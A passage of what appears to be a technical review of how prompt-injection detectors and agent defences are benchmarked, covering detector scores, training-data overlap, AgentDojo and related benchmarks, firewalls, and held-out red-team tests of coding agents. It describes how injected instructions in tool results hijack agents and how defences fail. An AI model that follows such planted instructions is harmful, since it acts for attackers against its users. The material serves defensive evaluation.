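| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen scanners on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor was one of the best on AgentDojo and one of the worst on τ-bench, and Sheltron did the opposite. The rank correlation for detection was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench.

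With only fifteen detectors, chance could plausibly explain any correlation below about 0.38, so the two larger figures are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The individual reversals are firmer evidence. PIGuard's 95% intervals were 93.1% to 96.1% on BIPIA and 0% to 4.4% on AgentDojo, and even a very unstable threshold is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

New attack wording alone had little effect on detection rates. When Liu replaced AgentDojo's three attack templates with five others, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% of attacks, Prismor 79.4% and PIGuard 7.9%, all slightly more than before. Detection rates changed much more when the surrounding text, the attack's style and its position changed together.

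### What the detectors had learned from

PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu searched it for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and clean texts. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails. It contained none of the attacks in the test half.

PIGuard's developers kept BIPIA's test attacks out of its training data, which is standard practice. But the training and test halves of BIPIA's attacks have the same origin, and BIPIA's rules insert them into the same kinds of text. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard detected 97.9% of attacks across both halves and 95.1% in the test half alone. Keeping the exact attacks out of training made the test only slightly harder, because the test items otherwise resembled the training data.

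The same problem affects the safety model that Oblakov and colleagues built. It caught 99.9% of 4,417 Russian injections, but they report that at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps the training data. Removing the known overlap would barely change the score, because the model missed only four attacks. Even if all four were among the remaining 3,220, it would still have caught 99.9% of those. However, the researchers assembled the test set themselves, and the remaining items may closely resemble the training data without being copies. The model caught 88% of English versions of the same attacks, and the lower rate could reflect that resemblance or a training set weighted towards Russian.

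PIGuard's training data also allowed a more controlled comparison. It contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only in short prompts that paired each one with a generic task. Liu had planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, so every attacked result had the same form, whether or not its instruction was in the training data. PIGuard caught 52.1% of results containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. With only nine instructions in the second group, the comparison could have missed a small benefit from training on the instructions, but it would probably have shown a large one.

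Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had none of this overlap. Its makers released the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five public sources in that data that contain injections aimed at agents and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions. The sources do contain other instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that training on the particular attacks matters much less.

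This would also explain Prismor's results. Its makers trained it on collections of prompts. AgentDojo's attack texts openly address the model, much as an attacker typing into a chat would. The instructions in τ-bench's product names read differently, and Prismor missed most of them.

But Liu could audit only two detectors, and the search could find only exact copies. The explanation also fits other detectors less well. The documentation for Prompt Guard 2 mentions no training on agent inputs, yet it caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron's makers trained it on such inputs, but it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's attacks. Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard. The form of the training data probably matters a great deal, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the detectors' other differences.

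Undisclosed training data makes some scores hard to interpret. Wolf Defender's makers report testing it on attacks taken from AgentDojo but have not published what they trained it on, so its score of 73.8% may partly reflect attacks it saw in training. One of Liu's judges avoids this problem on AgentDojo because the training data of its underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, ends in December 2023, six months before the benchmark appeared. This judge caught 55.3% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 78.3% on τ-bench, fewer than Horizon-Labs on both.

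Developers can change how tool results are formatted. Removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positives by two thirds, but PIGuard still wasn't a useful detector for AgentDojo. At a 1% false positive rate, its detection rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.0%. The rate for Protect AI's second detector rose from 0.5% to 13.2%, which still left most attacks undetected.

### Attacks with other goals

All of AgentDojo's attacks are designed to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA's attacks have a wider range of goals, and Liu found that nearly every method missed whole groups of these attacks.

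The attacks in the hardest group contain instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, detected 93% of these. The next best method, the first version of Prompt Guard, detected 39%, and no other method detected more than 20%. On the other groups, the methods had different weaknesses. Sheltron detected 87% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The judge based on Qwen showed roughly the opposite pattern, doing better on those code attacks than on the attacks that changed the answer.

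Missing a harmless injected request may do the user little harm, and it may be reasonable for a detector designed to find dangerous instructions to let it through. Missing attacks that distort the agent's answers is more worrying, because a check on outgoing tool calls wouldn't catch them either. The overall detection rate depends on the mix of attack goals in the collection, so a developer whose agent mainly writes summaries would need the detection rate for attacks that distort answers.

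### Different conclusions from the same benchmark

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) tested a range of open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard also came first in Liu's own BIPIA test, but he disputes the conclusion because, in his view, a high score on BIPIA does not show that a detector will perform well in an agent.

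The two BIPIA tests used very different benign items. Mozilla.ai compared 11,250 injected emails and 22,550 injected tables with 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for safety filters. The injected and benign items were therefore different types of text, in addition to differing in whether they contained an attack, so a detector's reaction to tables or chat prompts in general could have raised or lowered its score.

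Mozilla.ai reports precision and recall (another name for the detection rate) but no false positive rate, which can be calculated from those two figures and the set sizes. On the emails, PIGuard had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.79, so it flagged about 10,800 attacks and 2,900 benign prompts, or 26% of the benign prompts. The results on tables give the same percentage. In Liu's test, PIGuard at its default threshold flagged 0.2% of the benign items, which were clean emails, tables and code. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean tool results.

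The F1 scores in the comparison are also inflated, because the table test had twice as many injected items as benign ones. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored 0.80. PIGuard scored 0.91. Three other detectors scored 0.87 or 0.88 by catching essentially every attack while flagging more than half of the benign prompts.

A detector's results on one kind of document may not hold for another, as Mozilla.ai's figures show. A detector called Sentinel caught 82% of the injections in emails but only 2% of those in tables. Protect AI's second detector caught 58% and 4%. BIPIA uses the same list of attacks for both, so most of the difference came from the surrounding document.

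### Leaving a whole dataset out of training

Liu had only finished detectors and what their makers disclosed to work with. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors from scratch and could therefore control their training data. This data combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 items covering injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and benign text. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity after it read each item.

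In the usual test, the researcher sets aside some items from every dataset for testing and trains on the rest. A classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in this test. Fomin then trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The effect was especially large for ordinary email. One of the datasets consists entirely of benign business emails from Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not.

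Fomin suggests that a classifier can succeed by recognising which dataset a text comes from. Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only benign text, so recognising the source is enough to label their texts correctly. A separate classifier could identify a text's dataset from the same internal activity 89% of the time. One-sided datasets can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of attacks and benign texts also fell, from 94.5% to 69.1%, when that dataset was left out of training. Seven standard techniques for making a classifier depend less on its sources failed to close the gap.

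The fall in AUROC may be somewhat exaggerated, because a different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and pooling scores that aren't on quite the same scale can lower AUROC. Pooling doesn't affect accuracy on single datasets, which also fell, by between 1 and 25 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

Fomin also compared four wordings of a judge's instructions on a single model, whereas Liu used only one prompt. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, depending on the wording. The wording that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 91% of BIPIA's benign emails, which would make it useless for guarding an inbox. A published figure for "a language model judge" therefore depends as much on the prompt as on the model.

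### Choosing the benign texts

Jacob and colleagues, who argued in PromptShield for very low false positive rates, distinguish two places where a detector might run. An application developer's detector reads only the text that passes through that application, while a model provider's detector would also read ordinary chat messages. People have little reason to plant injections in their own chats, so almost every flag on those messages would be a false alarm.

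PromptShield's benign items include real chat messages as well as text from applications. The benchmark excludes tool calls and multi-turn conversations, so its figures are for a different kind of input from an agent's tool results. Liu's AgentDojo set does contain tool results, but it is far too small to measure the 0.1% false positive rate that Jacob and colleagues use, because one false alarm among its 195 distinct benign results is a rate of 0.5%.

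NotInject is Li and Liu's set of 339 benign texts containing words common in attacks. It has no attacks, so by itself it can measure only false positives. Because the texts are deliberately difficult, a detector's false positive rate on NotInject indicates how it would treat a newsletter about prompt injection, but is a poor guide to how it would treat a normal day's email.

Akinrele and Gowda combined NotInject with 339 injections from another collection, and tested detectors on this mixture and three other test sets. One detector was LLM Guard, an open toolkit whose injection scanner uses Protect AI's second detector. On the NotInject mixture, it caught none of the attacks at 1% false positives and one of the 339 at 5%. On a more conventional set, with 1,993 injections and 1,993 benign prompts, it caught a third of the attacks at 5% false positives, more than the researchers' own models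 that they compared it with.

The results of Akinrele and Gowda's own detectors also depended on the test set. A DeBERTa model caught 74% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the test items came from the same datasets as its training items. It caught 35% on the NotInject mixture and 10% on the conventional injection set. This variation matters more than the low figures, because they trained the model on only 694 prompts and a better-trained detector might do well on all of these sets.

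The simplest detector, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, had the best F1 score on the NotInject mixture. When the researchers added a few hand-written indicators for typical attack phrases, its detection rate at 1% false positives dropped from 23% to 1%. The indicators would help against plain attacks, but they also respond to NotInject's harmless texts, which were chosen because they contain such wording.

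### One detector in several tests

Protect AI's second detector appears in all of these comparisons except PromptShield. The table gives its results at the default threshold wherever the researchers reported both kinds of error or enough data to calculate them.

| Test | Injected items | Detection rate | Benign items | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, AgentDojo | Tool results | 58.6% | Tool results | 20.0% |
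| Liu, BIPIA | Emails, tables and code | 9.0% | Emails, tables and code | 12.6% |
| Mozilla.ai, emails | Emails | 58% | Chat prompts | About 25% |
| Mozilla.ai, tables | Tables | 4% | Chat prompts | About 25% |
| Fomin | Indirect injections from several datasets | 8% | Benign items from several datasets | 4.2% |

Each row is a valid measurement of the same detector, but quoting only one could make the detector look mediocre or useless. On BIPIA, its AUROC was 0.32, which is worse than chance.

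The studies agree that a good score on familiar data overstates a detector's performance on other data, and that no detector leads on every collection. Liu tested finished products. Fomin trained models and varied the test data, as did Akinrele and Gowda. Because the methods differed, an oddity in one is unlikely to explain all three results. The studies also agree that a test needs benign items of the kind the scanner will read in use. Only Mozilla.ai's endorsement of PIGuard conflicts with this, and it came from a test whose benign items were chat prompts.

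### How much a small suite can prove

Developers can also test outbound scanners on fixed collections. Waldrep's *We built a test corpus for AI agent egress security tools* describes agent-egress-bench, a test suite for proxies and similar tools that inspect traffic between an agent and the network. The suite covers traffic in both directions. Each case is a file containing the traffic, the correct verdict and the reason for it. A small program feeds the cases to the tool and records what the tool blocks.

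At its launch in March 2026, the suite had 72 cases. A tool should block 56 of them and allow the other 16, which are benign. The categories divide as follows, with the benign cases included in the counts:

| Subject | Cases | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 41 | 33 on secrets in outgoing web requests, 8 on sequences of calls that together send data out |
| Injection | 22 | 15 on planted text in web content, 7 on altered tool descriptions |
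| Both | 9 | Secrets and injections in the arguments of tool calls |

A high score on the whole suite could therefore come mostly from finding secrets. A developer worried about planted text would have to look at the results for the 22 injection cases, which are split into categories of only seven or eight cases each.

A scanner that gives the right verdict on all eight cases of planted text in fetched web pages could still get nearly a third of similar cases wrong. If its true success rate were 69%, it would get eight out of eight about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, a scanner that flags none of the 16 benign cases could have a true false positive rate of up to about 17%.

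Even these calculations are generous, because they treat the cases as a random sample of real traffic. Waldrep chose them to cover different techniques, which is sensible for finding gaps in a tool but doesn't show how common each technique is. A failure on such a suite is more informative than a success, because it identifies a specific kind of traffic the tool lets through.

By May 2026 the suite had more than doubled, to 151 cases (37 of them benign) in 17 categories, according to Waldrep's *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn*. The only tool with a published score at that point was Waldrep's own product, Pipelock. It blocked 96.2% of the applicable attacks and none of the benign traffic. With only 37 benign cases, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 8%.

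Pipelock and the suite have the same author, which gives the tool an advantage much like PIGuard's on BIPIA. Waldrep did publish Pipelock's results in its weak categories, including one in which it blocked only half of the cases. The scoring leaves out cases that a tool doesn't claim to support. This is fair to specialised tools, but it means two tools can have the same percentage on different sets of attacks.

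### Without an agent or an attacker

All of these tests end with the scanner's verdict. Liu's replay involves no language model, so it can't show whether an agent would have obeyed an injection that the scanner missed.

The replay also follows the correct path through each task. A real agent sometimes searches for the wrong thing, opens files it doesn't need or repeats a failed call, and the scanner has to scan those results too. Error messages and irrelevant documents could raise or lower the false positive rate. The records in AgentDojo and τ-bench are also tidier than real web pages, and Liu expects the exact rates to change in use.

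Also, no one in these tests tried to get past a particular detector. The attacks came from published lists written before the test. Liu therefore treats his detection rates as upper bounds, since an attacker who knew which detector was in place could rewrite a failed attack and try again. Fomin gives the same caution about leaving out whole datasets, which tests a detector on unfamiliar text but not against an attacker who adapts to it. This problem affects false positive rates less, because an attacker can't control how a detector scores the user's ordinary email.

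## Tests inside a working agent

An end-to-end test runs an agent on a task with the scanner in place and checks what the agent did. Unlike a test on a fixed collection of texts, it also shows whether the agent can still do its job when the scanner interferes.

### How an end-to-end test runs

Most of these tests use AgentDojo or copy its design. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a *state*, which is the data in its accounts and inboxes, and tools that read or change that data. A case from the bank runs as follows:

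1. The test program fills the bank with invented accounts, past payments and files. It puts an attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a bill.
2. The agent receives the *user task*, which is to pay the bill in a named file.
3. The agent reads the file, and the attack text enters its context. The text asks for an *injection task*, such as sending money to the attacker.
4. When the agent stops, one short program checks whether the correct payment went out, and another checks whether the attacker got paid.

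The two checks are separate, so an agent can pay the bill, the attacker, both or neither. Both checks are ordinary code because a language model judging the result would have to read the attack text and might follow its instructions too.

Within each environment, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which made 629 cases. A later version has 949. Running the user tasks without an attack gives the benign utility.

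An agent can have a low attack success rate without resisting the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also run each injection task as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent can do it at all.

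### Other benchmarks

InjecAgent is a much simpler test that gives the agent a ready-made tool result containing an injection and records whether the agent follows it. In Agent Security Bench, the agent plans its work in at least two stages and chooses tools for each. The tools take no arguments and return fixed text. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

τ-bench, the customer service simulation, has no attacks of its own. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who designed the Minimizer and the Sanitizer, added attacks that try to steal data.

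Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, kept AgentDojo's structure but made the tasks longer and less predictable. Their benchmark has 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks in shopping, software development on GitHub and daily life, which make 560 cases. They calculated these averages per user task:

| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
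| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn also differs from AgentDojo in two ways that matter more for scanners. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, while all of AgentDyn's do. Each AgentDyn task also contains at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must read to finish, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. A scanner that removes every instruction therefore does little damage on AgentDojo but can cause any AgentDyn task to fail.

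*AutoDojo* (2026) classes only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 user requests as fully specified. Another 30 leave details open, and 12 leave the action itself open. When the request leaves something open, an outbound scanner has less to compare a tool call with.

### The Minimizer and Sanitizer on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their two "firewalls" on the 949-case version of AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The Sanitizer removes injections from tool results, and the Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from tool calls. They also tested Protect AI's second DeBERTa detector for comparison.

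| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Protect AI's detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both firewalls | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

These figures come from the main table of the paper's later version. In the October 2025 version, the Sanitizer had a benign utility of 68% and an attack success rate of 0.02%, and both figures still appear in an appendix of the later version. Benign utility varied by several points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

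The detector stopped most attacks, but it also halved the number of tasks the agent completed without an attack. Liu's offline test suggests that false alarms caused the drop, since the same detector flagged at least one clean result in 69% of AgentDojo's tasks. If every false alarm had ruined its task, GPT-4o's completion rate would have fallen from 83% to about 26%. It fell to 41%, so GPT-4o probably finished some tasks without the text that the detector had removed.

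Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks and meets an attack in 10 of them. At these rates, it completes about 8,300 tasks with no defence, and about six attacks succeed. With the detector, it completes about 4,150 tasks and one attack succeeds. The detector therefore prevents five attacks but leaves more than 4,000 additional tasks unfinished. The Sanitizer prevents all six and leaves roughly 900 to 1,500 additional tasks unfinished. That could be worthwhile if the attacks would empty bank accounts, but probably not if they would only add a link to a message.

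#### Where the lost tasks went

The Minimizer sometimes altered information as well as removing too much of it. In one travel task, the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels in the simulation. The Minimizer replaced their names with those of famous real hotels, including the Ritz in Paris, on the grounds that the user wanted highly rated ones. With the Minimizer in place, benign utility in the travel environment fell from 75% to 47%.

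The Sanitizer's errors are harder to assess. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. They attributed seven to the agent and two to the Sanitizer. They report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and had no false positives, but their own examples include some. In one, the Sanitizer marked a genuine bill as unsafe. In another, it deleted an account number because the number didn't match the landlord's account in the user's request. These examples use a different prompt from the one the paper gives for the Sanitizer, so they may come from an earlier version, but they are still a reason to doubt the reported false positive rate of zero.

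Both firewalls also slow the agent down. The AgentDojo tasks took 511 seconds without an attack or a defence, 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer and 2,384 seconds with both.

#### Whether the second check could have helped

Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer brought no measured gain in security and reduced benign utility by 10 to 16 points. However, AgentDojo couldn't have shown a security gain, because the Sanitizer alone already stopped almost all the attacks.

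On its own, the Minimizer reduced attack success by about two thirds. If it stopped the same share of attacks that got past the Sanitizer, a better attack that would otherwise succeed in 10% of cases would succeed in about 3%. But the Minimizer only removes data, so the benefit would depend on the attacker's goal. In a run where the attack text named the tools to use, the Minimizer cut attack success from 61% to 15% in the Slack environment but only from 38% to 22% in the banking environment, where attackers mostly want money.

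Bhagwatkar and colleagues created stronger attacks, and some got past the Sanitizer. They don't report how the two firewalls together performed against these attacks, so the value of the second check remains unknown.

### The same defences on other benchmarks

On τ-bench, Protect AI's detector stopped every attack, but benign utility fell from 52% to 7%. In Liu's offline figures, the detector flagged at least one clean result in 80% of τ-bench tasks. If every flag made its task fail, benign utility would be about 10%, close to the measured 7%. A developer could therefore have foreseen the drop by running the detector on clean tool results, without attacks or an agent.

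The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on τ-bench, and the agent completed 59% of tasks with it, compared with 52% without it. With another model, Qwen3-32B, benign utility also rose, from 42% to 58%. Perhaps the rewritten results were easier for the agents to use. The rise has little to do with security, because it occurred with no attack present.

On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from about 68% to 16%, although the paper's abstract states that the firewalls achieve "perfect security with high utility" on all four benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that some of the attacker's tools do harmless things or return harmless-looking text, which the Sanitizer leaves alone. The benchmark still counts any call to such a tool as a successful attack. On InjecAgent, the success rate with the Sanitizer was 0.3% for GPT-4o and 3.0% for Llama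 3.3 70B.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also examined the benchmarks themselves, and found problems that affect both security and utility scores.

#### Attacks that overwrite the task

In some AgentDojo cases, the attack text replaces information that the user's task requires. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has overwritten the amount and account number. The agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attack. The benchmark records a failed task, although no defence that works on the remaining text could have prevented the failure.

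Some success checks are also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to send a colleague called Alice a summary of an article. The check requires Alice's inbox to contain exactly one new message. If the attacker also gets the agent to send Alice a link, the check fails even if she received a correct summary.

This second problem is partly a disagreement about definitions. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", so an extra message to Alice is supposed to count against the agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues want the measure to show only whether the user got what they asked for. Both definitions are reasonable, but they produce scores that can't be compared.

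Correcting the attack positions and the checks raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%, while its attack success rate stayed at 34%. On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer had seemed to help GPT-4o complete tasks under attack, since it completed 68% with the Sanitizer and 61% without it. On the corrected benchmark, the rates were almost the same, at 73% and 72%. The Sanitizer still prevented almost all the attacks.

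#### Attack tools that the agent never chose

Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw. After the agent chooses its tools for each stage, the benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the selection and runs it. It then counts that call as a successful attack, even if the agent would never have made it.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tool, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell to 9%. Their summary gives the original rate as 74%, but their detailed results give 67.5% for the undefended agent and 74% for one with a different defence. Letting the agent choose freely also cut the rate with the Sanitizer from 16% to 2.6%. Whichever original rate is right, a flaw in the benchmark caused most of the measured attack successes, both with and without the Sanitizer.

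The forced tools explain much less for Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate fell only from 63% to 53%. This model often called every available tool, which probably included the attacker's. Calling every tool also gave it a perfect benign utility score, because the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, not their order or whether it finished the task.

#### No measure of utility

InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a scanner that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. Protect AI's detector reduced attack success against GPT-4o to zero on InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks, which add wording that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A developer who saw only that score would not know that the same detector makes an agent almost useless on τ-bench.

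InjecAgent shows how much the detector depends on such wording. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the detector reduced the success rate of the enhanced attacks, which add this wording, from 93% to 12%. It reduced the success rate of attacks without the wording only from 69% to 67%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security evaluations and use their corrected AgentDojo instead. Results from InjecAgent can still help compare attacks, but they aren't a basis for choosing a defence.

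### Scanners that stop the agent from working

Wang and colleagues compared several scanners on AgentDojo and AgentDyn in their September 2026 tests of ActGuard, which traces unexpected tool calls back to the text that caused them. The table below shows their results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They say AgentDojo has 629 cases, but their averages match the 949-case version.

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
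|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 36.6% | 33.9% | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% |
| Protect AI's detector | 46.4% | 22.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 14.9% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 69.1% | 30.0% | 15.9% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 35.5% |
| CaMeL | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ActGuard | 68.0% | 59.9% | 0.4% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |

On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded slightly less often with Protect AI's detector or PIGuard than with ActGuard. But when there was no attack, the agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks with no defense, 10 with PIGuard and only one with Protect AI's detector. Blocking tool results can lower attack success simply because the agent can then do little of any task, whether the user's or the attacker's.

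CaMeL redesigns the agent rather than scanning its inputs and outputs. It translates the user's request into a program and controls where data may flow. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, so the zero completion rate partly reflects how much work it takes to set up.

Using GPT-4o, Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the detectors. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard mistook helpful instructions for attacks and brought utility close to zero, while Prompt Guard 2 let too many attacks through. Three of AgentDyn's makers also helped build PIGuard, which makes their criticism of it more convincing.

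AgentDyn probably overstates the damage for many agents, because every task in it depends on a third party's instruction. An agent that only looks up meetings in a calendar may rarely need such an instruction. AgentDojo probably understates the damage. A developer could estimate which benchmark is closer to their own agent by counting how often the agent's tasks depend on instructions in tool results.

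#### The cost of a correct flag

Even a scanner with no false alarms can reduce utility if it drops whole results. Prompt Guard 2 hardly affected benign utility on either benchmark, which fits its very low false positive rate in offline tests. Under attack, however, utility on AgentDyn fell from 35% to 20%. Most of this loss must have come from correct flags, where the scanner found an injection and removed the whole result, including information the task required.

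An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working can exploit this by sending an obvious injection. The Sanitizer and ActGuard remove only the suspect passage to avoid this problem, and both had much higher utility under attack than the detectors.

#### How much of ActGuard's result comes from the scanner

ActGuard has the best combination of scores in the table. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against it in only 4 of the 949 cases. Its benign utility is slightly higher than with no defence, but the difference is one task on each benchmark, which is too small to be meaningful.

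The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auditing tool calls, because ActGuard also gives the agent a long prompt. The prompt tells it to treat tool results as untrusted, refuse unrelated instructions in them, and keep using tools until the user's task is complete. These instructions could reduce attacks and raise utility without any scanning. Wang and colleagues removed other parts of the system one at a time but did not test the agent with this prompt alone.

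Their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash give reason to suspect that the prompt matters. When nobody was attacking, this agent completed 5% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence and 27% with ActGuard. Removing injections can't explain that improvement, because there were none. However, Prompt Guard 2 also raised the figure to 27%, so something else in the test may have held the undefended agent back.

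### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and newer models can behave differently. The most recent agent in Wang and colleagues' tests is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026. With no defense in place, it completed 70% of AgentDyn's tasks when not under attack, and attacks on it succeeded in 5.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini completed 47% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 51% of cases. The newer model was more capable and harder to hijack, contrary to the pattern that Debenedetti and colleagues saw in 2024.

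A scanner helps such an agent less. ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 5.4% to zero, but benign utility fell from 70% to 60% and utility under attack from 68% to 58%. At these rates, if the agent performed 10,000 tasks and met 10 attacks, ActGuard would prevent an average of about 0.5 successful attacks and leave about 1,000 more tasks unfinished. The size of the loss in benign utility is uncertain because it amounts to only six tasks out of 60, but the similar loss under attack suggests that it is real.

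The other scanners did far worse with DeepSeek. Benign utility was zero with both Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, and 13% with Prompt Guard 2. These figures may be unreliable. A defence that only repeats the user's request after each tool result raised GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 47% to 50% but cut DeepSeek's from 70% to 15%. Repeating a request shouldn't do so much harm, so part of the drop may come from how the researchers connected these defences to the newer model.

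DeepSeek's low attack success rate may also not hold for other attacks. AgentDyn uses AgentDojo's standard attack by default, a message that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. Its wording has been public since 2024, so a model released in 2026 may have learned to recognise it, and nobody outside the company that made the model can rule this out. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could rule it out for GPT-4o because its training data ended in October 2023, before AgentDojo existed.

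## Tests with attacks the defender has not seen

A scanner or a model may do well against AgentDojo's standard attack only because its makers have seen the text. In response, some testers keep their attacks secret from the company whose product they are testing, and others let the attacker revise the attack during the test.

### How a public suite wears out

Once an attack suite is public, developers can adjust their scanners until they catch everything in it. Copies of the attacks also spread through papers and code repositories, which companies collect as training text for language models. A later model may recognise a familiar attack but follow the same request when it is reworded. Both effects raise the score, and outsiders can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to a new attack.

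Eventually the scores stop distinguishing one model from another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's safety report, said the company had retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out two older injection tests for the same reason.

Held-out attacks prevent this kind of tuning. The testers write the attacks, keep them from the developer and report only the results. But testers usually develop attacks by trying them on existing models, and those models then look worse than others. Anthropic now uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark's attacks come from a competition, and Anthropic warns that the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be compared with the others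 because contestants had attacked that model.

A held-out attack is still fixed before the test starts, whereas an adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) shows that defences which do well against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's security researchers continuously run adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. Google also uses specialist teams to simulate attacks on its office software, and looks for new attacks through outside programmes.

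Many tests fall between these two kinds. An attacker tailors attacks to one model, and the testers then run them on a newer one. The attacks are new to the newer model, but nobody has tailored them to its weaknesses.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the best-known result of this kind. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs used the latest public versions on July 17, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5.

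The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results.

Both agents controlled Chrome through the same thin set of MCP tools, which Trajectory Labs wrote. This made the comparison more even but left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

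| Agent | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with the latest Claude models | Permission checks and other safeguards off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

#### How much zero successes can establish

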